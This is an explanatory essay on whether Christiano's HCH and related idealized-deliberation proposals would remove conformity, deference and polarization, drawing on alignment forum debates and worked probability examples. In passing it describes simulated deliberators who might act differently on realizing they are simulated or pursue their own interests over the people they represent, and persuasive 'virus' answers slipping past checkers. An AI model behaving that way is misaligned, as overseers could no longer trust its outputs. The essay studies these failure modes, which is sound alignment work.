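# Whether idealization removes social biases from simulated human deliberation

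## Human copies consulting copies, and the three social biases

Idealization means replacing a person's actual judgment with the judgment they would reach under better conditions. People are often wrong about what they want and how to get it, and a machine that copied their judgment would copy those errors too. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence do what people want, have therefore proposed that a machine should follow the conclusions a person would reach with unlimited time, good faith and room to reflect. One such proposal lets the person consult as many simulated copies of themselves as the question needs.

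People who consult others drift towards what those around them think, accept answers they ought to check, and come out of discussions with more extreme views than they had going in. These are social biases, systematic errors in judgment that come from how people respond to the judgments of others. There is only indirect evidence on whether a person who deliberated only with copies of themselves would be free of these biases, because nobody can yet simulate a human being. The evidence comes from experiments on ordinary people in somewhat better conditions than usual, and on groups of language models, the programs behind chatbots. How well this evidence applies depends on who would be talking to whom in the idealized process.

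### A tree of copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself who also has a machine. A copy here is an exact simulation of one person, with that person's knowledge, habits and dispositions. The name HCH is also recursive, since it is short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano, who first published the essay in January 2016, called HCH the best way he knew to precisely define a person's "enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

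Hugh answers a question himself if he can. If it is too hard, he breaks it into smaller questions, gives each to a separate copy of himself, and builds his answer from their replies. Each copy treats his own question the same way. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, gives the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it but sees that he could with three lemmas, A, B and C, so he gives one to each of three copies. The copy with A finds that he too needs three lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy with Aa sees a proof at once and sends it back. A copy can also report that he made no progress. Messages pass almost entirely between an asker and the copies he asked, so, as Vaniver notes, copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

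Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, wondered how the process ever ends. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy will do the same, and no one does any work. Kennaway suggested a rule that Hugh may pass down only questions smaller than the one he received. Even with that rule, he thought the machine would only return the answer Hugh would have reached alone, but faster. If he is right, the tree gives Hugh more time without changing how he thinks, so any social biases he has would remain.

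Christiano also wrote the idea out more formally, in an essay that *Epistemology of HCH*, a later forum post on the different ways of understanding HCH, treats as its forerunner: Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. Take a function J that accepts any question and returns an answer at once. A person receives a question Q and has a few days to work on it. They may reason, write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend, and they may also call J on any other question, as often as they like. Write R^J(Q) for the answer they settle on at the end. R^J is then itself a function from questions to answers, and it ought to be at least as good as J, because the person can use everything J returns and think further. Considered judgment is the case where the further thinking changes nothing:

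J = R^J, that is, J(Q) = R^J(Q) for every question Q.

In chess, for example, a person can decide whether White wins from some position by calling J on every position White could reach in one move. If J is right about those, the person will be right about this one. The person can recognize checkmate without J, so correct answers about the end of the game lead to correct answers about earlier positions, back to the start, provided the person takes care with games that repeat positions. A question such as how best to get to the moon doesn't divide as neatly into smaller questions, so Christiano relies on the person's ability to look into every intermediate question they can think of.

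Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one J has the required property, as long as J may answer partly at random. But when a chain of questions leads back to its starting point, several functions can satisfy the equation, including some with self-sustaining wrong answers.

### The size of one tree

An infinite tree is hard to picture, and a commenter called cousin_it asked Christiano about a finite one: ten levels, ten questions per person, a day of thinking each. One person sits at the top, ten below, a hundred below them, and so on to the tenth level. The total is

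1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1)/9 = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or a little over three million years of one person's work. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, if copies could also pass along pointers to material too long to read in full. He admitted that most people were less hopeful. The reply was that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

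The objection is stronger than the total of 1.11 billion person-days suggests, because of how the tree distributes the work. A billion of those days belong to copies on the bottom level, who each have one day and nobody to consult. The person at the top receives ten answers, each condensing 111,111,111 person-days of work (about 300,000 years), and has one day to read and combine them.

### Time, good faith and reflection

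The three idealizing conditions enter HCH in different ways, and unlimited time enters least directly. Rafael Harth, commenting on the same post, describes HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the amount of time each copy gets. The time an asker spends waiting for his copies doesn't count against his own limit. Christiano's formal version allows a few days per question. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey of related designs by the research organization Ought, allows fifteen minutes and treats HCH as the limiting case in which the number of helpers is unlimited. Nobody in plain HCH thinks for a long time, even though the tree of copies has no size limit. A change of mind that would take one person a month of living with a problem therefore cannot happen unless the copies can somehow spread it across written questions and answers.

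Good faith means that every participant wants the right answer and has no rival aim, such as winning, status or approval. Nothing in HCH enforces this. Two people with identical aims can still be rivals if each wants to be the one who turns out right. HCH's defenders therefore can't infer good faith just because all the copies share one person's aims and seem to have nothing to compete over. *Epistemology of HCH* lists the guarantees that Christiano asks of the human ("cooperative", "intelligent", "reasonable") and says they are about as hard to define precisely as human values. Christiano's own hopes for the workable versions of HCH apply when the person is suitably prudent and wise, a condition many people don't meet.

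In HCH, a person in the tree can reflect by asking a copy "How should I approach this question?", or by asking for a better method, a missed consideration, or a flaw in the plan. Christiano's formal essay gives the example of a four-year-old, who would do no better on political economy with this machinery than with a first guess, because it would not occur to the child to ask how to approach the question. An adult with only a few seconds would also fail, having no time to use the reply. Reflection in HCH therefore depends on the person already having the habit of asking such questions and having enough time to act on the answers.

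*Epistemology of HCH* describes a rival idealization, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, as what someone would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option, and knew enough about their own thinking to catch their biases. That definition includes freedom from bias, whereas HCH specifies only a procedure, so one can ask whether the procedure would remove the biases.

### A tree is not an assembly

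Copies arguing around a table belong to a different, older proposal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out a precise goal for an AI, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling one. In a forum post, *formalizing value extrapolation*, he summarized the idea as taking an emulation of a human, giving it a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. He expected the emulated person to begin by making the environment extremely pleasant, and then perhaps to create a community of emulations, of other people or of themselves, to work with.

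In such a community, called here a standing assembly, the members persist. They remember what the others said last week, can form reputations and friendships, and can continue for as long as they like. Commenters on the post saw problems with this persistence. One argued that early choices about the environment would shape all later ones, so the outcome might be chaotic. Another thought it would be far too hard for one person to organize a society of emulations and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. A third imagined a captive who is made to work on a moral question for the rest of his life, grows resentful, and gives the wrong answer out of spite.

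A copy in plain HCH has no earlier exchanges to remember. He receives one question, may ask other copies some of his own, returns one answer, and then ceases to exist. Ought describes several designs between plain HCH and the assembly, each of which lets copies see more of one another's work. In one, an asker can send follow-up messages to a copy he has already consulted, as in the variant known as strong HCH. Another keeps each copy's workspace after he has answered, so that later copies can revise it. A third lets a copy retrieve the record of the entire tree and have other copies examine it.

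### Conformity, deference and polarization

Conformity means moving towards a view because others hold it, further than their opinions justify as evidence. For example, a woman remembers that the pharmacy closes at six, but accepts that it closes at seven because three friends say so, even though she knows they are all repeating what one neighbour said. Changing her mind would have been sensible if each friend had read the shop's sign for themselves.

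Suppose that six and seven are equally likely beforehand and that anyone who reads the sign remembers it correctly 70% of the time. If three friends read it independently and agree, they are right with probability 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If all three are repeating what they heard from one neighbour who is right 70% of the time, the probability is still only 70%. A listener who is 93% confident in the repeated answer has conformed and is overconfident by 23 percentage points.

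Deference is accepting someone else's answer instead of checking it, and it becomes a bias when the trust exceeds that person's reliability. Most people are right to defer to a pharmacist about doses. A homeowner defers too much if they order a kitchen from the builder's measurements without checking them, even though the builder has already been wrong twice.

Polarization covers two patterns that people often confuse. In a group shift, a group becomes more extreme in the direction it already leaned. For example, parents on a school committee who mostly favour some limits on phones might discuss the issue and then vote for stricter limits than most of them had wanted at the start. In a split into camps, two sides move further apart. A town meeting about a cycle lane can leave its supporters keener and its opponents more opposed.

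### Where each bias could enter the tree

People can conform only if they can see that others agree. In Vaniver's example, Hugh doesn't see any agreement, because his three copies worked on three different lemmas. But a careful Hugh will sometimes ask several copies the same question, varying the wording or the method, to check whether their answers agree. If ten copies faced the identical question in identical circumstances, exact simulation would make their answers identical, so ten answers would be no more evidence than one. If every copy makes the same mistake because they share the same mind and information, consulting more copies won't reveal it. Hugh would therefore be conforming to himself if he treated the copies' answers as independent evidence. Varying the method makes agreement stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether the likely mistakes lie in the method or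 in Hugh.

The wording of a question can also put pressure on the copy below. A copy who is asked "Why is this bridge unsafe?" learns what the asker believes. Vaniver suggested that Hugh might pass down the whole chain of earlier questions so that copies could notice when they were going in circles. A copy who reads that chain learns what everyone above him is inclined to believe.

The top person in the ten-level tree cannot recheck 300,000 years of work in a day. He can spot-check it, or send a copy to look for errors and then take that copy's word. HCH therefore requires some deference, and what matters is whether the trust matches the reliability of the answers. Ought describes a failure in which an intermediate worker returns a mistaken response, whoever uses it is not careful enough, and the mistake reaches the final answer. Workers can make this worse by failing to convey how far others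 can rely on their results. An asker who knows that the answer came from himself might trust it too much, because he would have said the same, or he might be unusually alert to his own weak spots. The definition of HCH doesn't determine which.

Polarization would most obviously arise from a one-sided supply of arguments. Suppose Hugh leans towards yes and asks ten copies of himself for the most important consideration. The copies also lean towards yes, so most of what they send back supports it, and he ends the day more confident than he began. If the copies gathered their material from further copies in the same way, the arguments had already been selected several times before they reached him. The result has the same form as a group shift, even though no group met. Greater confidence is reasonable when the reasons are good and the search was fair, but it is a mistake to treat a one-sided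 sample of arguments as the whole case.

Other routes to social bias are closed as long as copies cannot see each other's work. The copy with lemma B never learns what the copy with lemma A concluded, so he cannot conform to a majority or defer to the copy who sounds most certain. Copies also cannot egg each other on, because they never spend time together. Plain HCH cannot split into camps either, because that takes two sides that last long enough to move apart, and copies assigned to argue for and against a proposal give their arguments to a single asker and then vanish. Two separate trees that start from differently worded versions of one question could still reach very different conclusions, but not by reacting to each other.

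All these channels are open in a standing assembly, and Ought's additions open some of them in the tree. For example, a copy who can inspect the whole record can see what most copies think. Ought proposes inspection because each copy might act sensibly on the little he sees while the computation as a whole goes wrong unnoticed. Keeping copies apart therefore prevents some biases but makes some errors harder to find.

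### Gone, untriggered or caught

If someone ran HCH and the final answer showed no trace of conformity, one explanation would be that Hugh had lost the bias, and would now stick to the closing time he remembers even when his friends all repeat the same neighbour. This is unlikely in plain HCH, because each copy starts with the original Hugh's dispositions, and whatever he learns about himself in his few days is lost unless he writes it into a question or an answer. Members of an assembly live on, so their dispositions might change.

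The disposition to conform may instead be intact but untriggered. Its trigger is seeing other people agree, and a copy working alone on lemma B never sees that. The absence of conformity would then hold only while the copies work alone. If they read one another's answers, perhaps to find mistakes, the conformity could return at full strength.

The remaining possibility is that the bias affected answers somewhere in the tree and another copy corrected them before they reached the top. The record would then contain biased answers lower down and corrected ones above. Christiano's optimism relies on the hope that careful checking removes errors faster than it adds them. But the copy who checks has the same dispositions as the copy who erred, so a check is most likely to work when the checker's situation differs, for example if he has not seen the agreeing answers or has been told to look for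 arguments on the other side.

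## The view that better conditions remove the biases

On the optimistic view of HCH, people conform, defer too much and polarize mainly because of the situations they are in, and a person who consults only copies of himself is in none of those situations. For example, a junior doctor on a ward round hears the consultant prescribe what looks to her like twice the right dose, but she says nothing. The round has to finish by ten, the consultant outranks her and will write her next reference, and hospital managers want to avoid recording another error this month. Even if she were just as timid, she could speak up if she had an hour to check the dose, the consultant had no power over her career, and he and the managers cared only about the patient.

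Copies of one person seem to escape these pressures. A copy in HCH cannot promote, dismiss or embarrass the copy who consults him, and neither outranks the other. A copy has no reputation to protect, because he ceases to exist once he has answered. His time is limited, but he can hand unfinished work to other copies, so he never has to bluff. If good faith holds, nobody in the tree gains from anyone else's mistake.

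### Wanting approval with nobody to give it

Holders of this view can grant that each copy keeps the person's dispositions. A copy may want approval as much as the original does but have nobody to get it from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar point about himself in the comments on his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, in which he pictures an idealized self as a kind of ghost who can see the whole world but stands outside society. When Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked whether the ghost would inherit Carlsmith's desire for status, Carlsmith answered that it would start out wanting status as much as he does but could not get it in the normal ways. It might, he said, try to impress imagined peers or win status for the Joe it had left behind. He expected, though, that a ghost who could see the whole world would gradually lose interest in how one man was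 doing in it. Wei Dai saw no reason to imagine his own idealized self that way.

Carlsmith's ghost is alone, which makes his case easier. Copies in a standing assembly would have an audience, and someone who likes to be the cleverest person in the room might try to be the cleverest of a thousand copies. In plain HCH, a copy's only audience is the asker, whose opinion of him can never help or harm him. The argument from circumstances is therefore much stronger for HCH than for the assembly.

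This view also explains some kinds of yielding better than others. The doctor keeps quiet to avoid the consequences of speaking up. The woman who accepts her friends' word about the pharmacy's closing time risks nothing by disagreeing with them. She misjudges how strong their agreement is as evidence, and she could do that even with unlimited time and the best intentions.

### The ideal speech situation

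The hope that good conditions will free people to reason well has an older form in the early work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In what he called an ideal speech situation, people judge one another's assertions only by reason and evidence, and seek only a rational consensus. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, make or question any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs without hesitation. No coercion, internal or external, may stop them from using these rights.

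These rules would give the junior doctor the right to question the dose and forbid the consultant to punish her for it. HCH satisfies some of the rules better than any hospital could, because no copy can threaten another, but it satisfies others less well. The copy working on lemma B cannot take part in the work on lemma A or question assertions he never sees. If he thinks the asker has posed the wrong question, he can say so in his answer, but the asker alone decides what to do about it.

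The ban on internal coercion makes it harder to use Habermas's ideal as support for HCH. A rule can stop the consultant from punishing the doctor, but she may still be afraid of him. If an ideal speech situation has no inner pressure to agree by definition, then it is also free of conformity partly by definition, and we can't infer from it what real people, or exact copies of them, would do if they followed the other rules. The shared aim also differs slightly from good faith as HCH needs it. People who want a consensus have a reason to give way when they are the last to disagree, and only the requirement that the consensus be rational counts against doing so.

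In the 1970s critics objected that nobody could prove a description of the ideal completely correct, so oppression might arise or persist in its gaps. In 1983 Habermas stopped speaking of a known ideal situation and tried to derive the rules from what people already presuppose when they argue. For example, someone who argues that objections never deserve a hearing expects a hearing for that objection. Habermas called this a performative contradiction. He accepted that a presupposition needs revision if someone can criticize it without contradicting themselves this way. This version suits the defenders of HCH better because they do not have to claim a full list of good conditions in advance, though they do need participants who would notice a missing condition.

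### Emulated people in a safe environment

Wei Dai proposed more concrete conditions in a December 2018 forum post. He imagined emulations (simulations of human brains detailed enough to think as the originals do) living in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment with other humans for company. An AI's ultimate goal would be defined by whatever this group would settle on after full reflection. Because running the emulations would take far too much computing power, the AI would begin by learning from real people, whose wishes are good evidence of what the idealized group would want. The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest by alignment researcher Rohin Shah, notes that the AI should therefore follow the idealized group if real people's values became corrupted and began to differ from the group's.

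Wei Dai wanted to keep people away from powerful agents who might manipulate them, and from situations too unlike the ones in which their judgment developed. His example in the comments was a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether she may shut the game down, and whether it matters if she saves it first, if she saves it but never means to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. He did not think gut feelings formed in ordinary life could settle these questions, and hoped that slow reflection in a safe place would do better. The commenter cousin_it, who had asked Christiano about the ten-level tree, thought instead that reflection was dangerous and that instinct was the check on it. For example, a person's grand theory of society might imply that a whole class of people should be killed, when he feels instinctively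 that this is wrong. Wei Dai later suggested treating instinct and deliberation as checks on each other.

If cousin_it is right, a long and well-meant discussion could lead copies to an extreme conclusion that none of them would have reached in an afternoon. Wei Dai's environment also does little about conformity. It keeps out manipulators, but he includes other humans because people need company, and company brings majorities, friendships and reputations.

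Shah objected instead to the distance between the idealized people and the events they judge. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that in many circumstances he would trust real people "with skin in the game" over idealized ones reasoning from somewhere comfortable. In the comments, he gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation method, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but experiencing it taught him something that descriptions had not.

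Christiano replied that the objection might hold for some forms of idealization but not in general. He argued that idealized people can choose whichever experiences they think best for reaching correct views, while real people are limited by competition and the technology of their day. Wei Dai added that idealized people could also wait until they had found a safe way to have those experiences. Shah then withdrew his remark about trusting real people more, but noted that an idealized person might decline to be waterboarded even when the experience was important for judging what to do about real people. Christiano accepted that idealization might distort judgment in two other ways. Idealized people might work out that they were in a simulation and behave differently as a result, or they might pursue their own interests at the expense of the real people they represented.

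Christiano's reply matters for social bias because an idealized person can choose her experiences, including which of other people's opinions she sees. A woman who knows she tends to defer to majorities could write down her own answer before looking at anyone else's. She could also ask to see the arguments without the names of the people who made them, or without a count of how many people each one convinced. Few committees give their members this much control. But she would take these precautions only if she already knew about her tendency and considered it a fault. Someone who thinks broad agreement is the best sign of truth would sincerely choose to spend his unlimited time among people who agree.

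Shah hoped to train the humans who supervise an AI until they no longer had such problems. He described using idealized humans as the alternative, which would change behavior indirectly by putting people in a safer environment. Training would change the disposition behind the behavior, while a safer environment would remove what triggers it. In a later issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he said that if a human has a desirable property, such as good reasoning habits, the much larger process built from that human's reasoning should have it too. A person who always asks three agreeing friends where they got their information would then pass that habit on to a billion copies, but a person without it would have to learn it from the process.

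### Whether checking removes errors faster than it adds them

Since good conditions do not prevent honest mistakes about what other people's agreement is worth, the optimistic view also needs an argument that copies will catch the biased answers other copies still produce. Christiano gives one in his formal essay on Arbital. He says that before each action he can record what he is about to do, then ask whether it might introduce an error and how to reduce that risk. He can repeat checks and comparisons in different ways to see whether the results agree. Before reading an answer, he can ask whether reading it might lead him into a mistake. He can also work extremely slowly, spreading the work over many questions so that nobody has to settle a large issue in one sitting.

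Repeating the work helps for a simple reason. Suppose each copy gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, meaning that one copy's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4%.

With five copies the figure falls to 5.8%, and with eleven to 1.2%. All of this improvement depends on the copies being independent, and copies of one person may not be. This is why Christiano advises repeating checks in different ways.

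Splitting the work into small steps makes the gain from voting much larger. Suppose a question takes ten steps, all of which have to be right, and a copy who does all ten is wrong 20% of the time. If the steps are equally risky, each goes wrong about 2.2% of the time, because 0.978 to the tenth power is roughly 0.8. If three copies do each step separately and the majority decides before anyone starts the next, a step goes wrong about 0.14% of the time and the whole answer about 1.4% of the time. Three complete attempts with one vote at the end take the same amount of work but fail 10.4% of the time. Small questions also give a copy less to conform to. If someone asks him only whether line 4 of a proof follows from line 3, he may not know which conclusion the asker wants.

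In most of the checks Christiano describes, though, one copy inspects another's answer, and nobody votes. He compares this to computing with parts that sometimes fail, where everything depends on whether the correcting step introduces more errors than it fixes. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong before a check, c the chance that the checker corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that he spoils a right one. After the check the share of wrong answers is

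e′ = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

If 20% of answers start out wrong (e), and each check corrects 50% of wrong answers (c) but spoils 5% of right ones (s), the first check lowers the error rate to 14%, the second to 11.3% and the third to 10.1%. With more checks, the rate approaches s/(s + c), about 9.1%. If the checker spoiled 15% of right answers instead of 5%, the first check would raise the error rate to 22%.

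Deference does little harm in this model. Suppose that four times out of five the checker accepts whatever he reads without thinking about it, so that he corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones. Both rates are a fifth of an attentive checker's, so the error rate still settles at 9.1%, but it takes 21 checks to come within a percentage point of that rate instead of three. A hospital couldn't check every prescription 21 times, but HCH can use as many copies as it needs, so here unlimited copies can make up for a bias that every copy still has.

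The result requires checkers to accept right and wrong answers equally readily, and there is reason to doubt that they would. Christiano warns that when he searches through every possible answer, he may find one that is very persuasive but inaccurate. Suppose such answers cut the chance of a correction from 50% to 10%, while checkers still change 5% of right answers to wrong ones. Then the first check raises the error rate from 20% to 22%, and further checks push it towards 33%. The model also relies on the independence assumption again, since it treats an error that one checker misses as no harder for the next to find.

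Christiano considers an extreme case, an answer he calls a virus. Anyone who reads it gives the same answer to whatever question they are working on, so it spreads from copy to copy. If every question received this answer, the process would be perfectly stable but useless. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions directly and would not answer those with a virus, and he is not sure that any such answer exists. He worries more about milder cases, in which a misleading answer spreads through related questions without being copied exactly. Exhaustive searches and questions that lead back to themselves make these cases more plausible.

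Checking first whether an answer is safe to read does not remove the danger, because some copy has to read it to find out, but one can limit how much that copy passes on. A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* imagined a supervising copy who sends many exploring copies into a locked room to pursue a risky line of thought. They write down their conclusion, and the supervisor reads it only if all of them pass a lie-detector test while saying they found nothing dangerous. This would catch copies who know that something has gone wrong, but not a copy sincerely convinced by a bad argument.

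On Arbital, Christiano calls his claim that checking eventually succeeds an "intuition". He expects that some level of scrutiny would catch every plausible virus-like failure. If no level would, he would restrict the process to questions that never lead back to themselves. How reliable a person must be before checking helps is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a proof in geometry and a judgment about whom to trust.

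### Questions without an independent answer

Every answer in the calculations above is either right or wrong. But the question for Christiano's machine is what it should do, and the answer depends on the person's values as well as on facts. Carlsmith argues that idealization runs into trouble when the answer depends on values. He criticizes the view that something is valuable for a person because that person would value it after some process of idealization. He lists the elimination of "biases" (his quotation marks) among the things people expect this process to do.

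One of Carlsmith's examples concerns conformity. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but she would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. It seems natural to say that the idealized Betty, who knows herself better, has got rid of a bias. Carlsmith contrasts her with Alfred, who dotes on a robot without feelings because he thinks it is a puppy. Alfred wants to make a puppy happy, so learning that it is a robot corrects him. Betty, however, may already have every fact about her cause right. To correct her, the idealization process has to trace a value to its psychological origin and discard it for that reason, and somebody has to decide which origins are bad.

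Judgments about factual questions can be checked against the facts. Carlsmith borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which the ideal judge of the time is whoever's judgment matches the actual time. Similarly, the sign on the pharmacy's door settles who is right about when it closes. If there is no truth about value apart from what the idealized person concludes, there is nothing comparable to check that person's conclusions against. A reader who believes in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes can resist Carlsmith here and define moral bias as a tendency to miss those truths. But that reader then needs some other way to know which conditions lead towards them.

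Carlsmith considers a test that does not mention truth, under which an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as when a speaker could have talked his audience into anything. By this test Betty's enthusiasm is suspect, since she would have taken up any cause Beatrice favoured. But love of one's home town and family is also suspect, because a child born elsewhere would have become attached to other places and people. Few people would want an idealization to remove those attachments. The test also misses influences that depend on content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers think afterwards that it enlightened them, but an altruist who has not yet read it might call it brainwashing.

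Deference makes the difficulty practical. Two sisters have to decide whether their father should move into a care home. The younger lives abroad and accepts the elder's judgment without looking into the matter herself. This is sensible on questions like how often he falls or whether he remembers to turn off the stove, because the elder sister visits every week and has usually been right. But the decision also depends on how much his wish to stay in his own house should count against his safety. If the younger sister defers on that as well, she may be avoiding a painful question that she ought to face. Or she may be acting on a value of her own, that whoever does the caring should have the larger say. Her phone call with her sister would look the same to an observer in either case. Removing her deference as a bias would mean deciding for her that she does not really hold that value.

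Running many copies of a person does not help. Some proposals would have the copies argue with one another and with other people, then vote. Carlsmith asks which norms and procedures would govern this, and doubts that anybody can pick out the best ones without relying on somebody's values. Suppose a hundred copies of a woman read different books and then decide how to divide her estate between the town library and malaria nets. Fifty-five want to give everything to the nets and forty-five want to give everything to the library. Under majority rule, the nets get the whole estate. If each copy controls an equal share, the library gets 45% of it. If changing her present will takes a three-quarters majority, the will stays as it is. Even if all the copies argued in good faith, that would not settle which rule they should use. The rules also affect the biases, since an open show of hands encourages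 conformity more than a secret ballot does.

*On the limits of idealized values* considers three possible sources for the rules, and Carlsmith sees problems with all of them. The rules might hold for everyone, whatever a person's attitudes. His most promising candidate here is giving people full information, but he suspects that a fully informed being would be so unlike the person it started from that its wishes might carry no authority. They might come from the person's actual attitudes, but these may not settle the matter, and relying on them gives her present views about how to reason a great deal of power over everything else she cares about. Or they might come from her idealized attitudes, but the process was supposed to find those. He concludes that hypothetical selves can advise people about what to value, and that people still decide how much authority to give the advice.

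### Small steps

Replying in the comments, Christiano agreed that "whatever an idealized version of me would judge good" does not work as a definition of goodness, but thought it a useful heuristic when people are badly placed to work out what is good, for example because they are busy fending off catastrophe or competing with each other. He wrote that it often seems possible to describe a version of oneself who is free of those troubles, whom one would trust more, and who could better judge how to continue. He added that nobody should accept just any idealization that approves of itself, and suggested avoiding this by taking small steps, with the version of oneself at each step approving the next.

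Another commenter described how such steps might begin. Someone trying to solve a hard philosophical problem while tired, stressed and cold should first get warm and rest. With more money and time, the same person might organize a conference and fly in experts. At each stage, the person passes the difficult questions to a version of themselves who has slightly more time and can presumably handle them at least as well. The commenter admitted having no strong argument for that presumption. Carlsmith called Christiano's version reasonable and thought people could defer to it even on how to continue idealizing.

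The reply answers part of the criticism. A person does not need a neutral theory of the best procedure to know that she reasons badly when exhausted or frightened, or that she should write down her own estimate before hearing her friends'. She can approve these changes now, for reasons she already accepts, and on factual questions she can test whether they work. The argument from circumstances therefore still holds for pressures that people recognize and want removed, such as the junior doctor's fear of a bad reference.

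Christiano conceded that the method soon loses its value. Once a few steps have dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems, people face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best, and eventually the original questions about what is good. He also thought that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and different processes could balance them differently. He found this easier to see in groups, where an early step can change who has power. If the hospital lets staff question prescriptions anonymously, the doctor will call it an improvement, but the consultant may feel that he has lost some of the authority he needs to run a ward, and both can claim to want only what is best for patients.

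A chain of approvals can also drift. If each step has a 2% chance of a mistake that the person taking it cannot see, fifty steps have about a 64% chance of at least one. Later selves may notice and fix the mistake, as Christiano would expect, or they may have come to like the result. The person who approves each step also still has the dispositions that the steps are supposed to correct or avoid triggering. Betty would reject her enthusiasm if she knew where it came from, but she has to agree to find out first, and she may well ask Beatrice for advice before agreeing.

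## The view that copies keep the biases of the person copied

Critics of HCH start from the point that an exact copy of Betty would want to impress Beatrice as much as Betty does, because a simulation without that wish would be a simulation of somebody else. A faithful copy has the person's faults as well as their strengths, and making a thousand copies multiplies the available labour without adding anyone who thinks differently. On this view, the failures of committees and offices will recur in a tree of copies unless copying removes their cause.

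### The infinite bureaucracy

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this case in a 2022 forum post. He wrote it as a rant, calling HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy", and warned readers that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

Defenders of HCH say that its members would all be trying to help, unlike officials who play departmental politics. Wentworth replied that most real officials are decent people who are also trying to help. He thinks their organizations still go wrong because coordination is hard, because work suffers when it passes from one person to another, and because selection pressures operate regardless of anyone's intentions. For example, suppose every department head in a city sincerely overrates the importance of their own department, some more than others. Without any scheming, those who overrate it most argue hardest for money and get it, so after ten years most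 of the city's staff work for the people with the worst judgment.

Wentworth also cited an experiment by Ought, in which people worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person had about five minutes, wrote their thoughts in a shared document and passed it on. A participant told Wentworth that people spent their turns catching up on the notes and repeating one another's work, until someone, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle in five minutes.

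The relay tested how well people can divide up work, so it is weak evidence about social bias. If anything, the solver succeeded by refusing to rely on what others had written. But the difficulty of explaining an idea would also affect copies. Rohin Shah, who had predicted the result, wrote beforehand that this would be hard even between two copies of himself if only one knew the answer. He would have been significantly more optimistic with thirty minutes per person.

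### Shared aims and free labour

In the comments, Wei Dai asked why the failures of human organizations should recur in HCH. Wei Dai's reasoning was that people in real organizations have different interests, even when most of them consciously want to help, and are expensive, so organizations have to economize on them, while copies have the same aims as one another and cost nothing. Wentworth answered that the units in HCH would still imitate humans, since that was the purpose of the design. He doubted that either difference mattered much in practice. If adding coordinators kept improving results, he would expect organizations to hire them until they were the largest item in the budget, but most organizations don't.

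Wei Dai's doubts came from economics. Theories of why firms exist and where markets waste resources assume people want different things, and without that assumption most of the waste disappears from the models. Wentworth had read the same literature and concluded that the main difficulty was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made the result better or worse. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, but he argued that people need the information even when they share a goal.

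Another commenter supported him with a story from the early pandemic. The members of a shared house were spending hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They replaced the rules with a charge. Each person calculated their own risk and paid the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. Although everyone trusted each other to be honest, the charge saved a great deal of negotiation, because each person could see from it how much their risks affected the others.

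Wei Dai accepted the example but still wanted to know why shared aims and unlimited free labour together would not be enough. Detailed and costly work need not be an obstacle for a process with that much labour.

Wentworth replied that most of the startups he had worked for had about twenty people who broadly shared a goal, yet still had plenty of coordination problems. He granted that even these people reflexively distorted credit a little, but he expected copies to do the same. They would, he thought, hold back evidence against their own answers, avoid tests that might prove them wrong, and blame other branches of the tree when something failed.

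Whether good faith prevents a social bias depends on what causes it. A salesman who hides a car's faults to earn his commission has no reason to continue once the commission is gone. But a cook who is too proud to notice that her guests leave the soup will keep missing it, even if she sincerely wants to know whether the soup is good. Wentworth's startups can't show how much of the problem is unintentional, like the cook's, because people at a startup have careers and shares to think about even when they get along.

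### Messages that suit every copy

Wentworth's other argument is that the messages reaching the top of a large tree would be the ones people found hardest not to pass on, whether or not they were true. A copy far down might ignore his question and instead argue that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is gripping enough, the copy who asked him passes it up, and so does the next one. A large tree would produce many such messages. Leaving out contrary evidence makes a message more gripping, so the reflex to hide that evidence would help such messages spread.

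Identical minds can make this much worse. Suppose that 30% of people would pass on a certain false alarm, which starts at the bottom of a ten-level tree and has nine readers above it, including the person at the top. If the readers are different people chosen at random, all nine accept it with probability

0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002, or about 1 in 50,000.

If they are all copies of one person chosen at random, and accepting the alarm depends only on character, the probability that all of them accept it is 30%, because either they all do or none do. The true figure would be lower, since a copy's response also depends on his question and on what else he has read that day. But one sceptic can stop an error in a varied team, and a tree of copies may have none.

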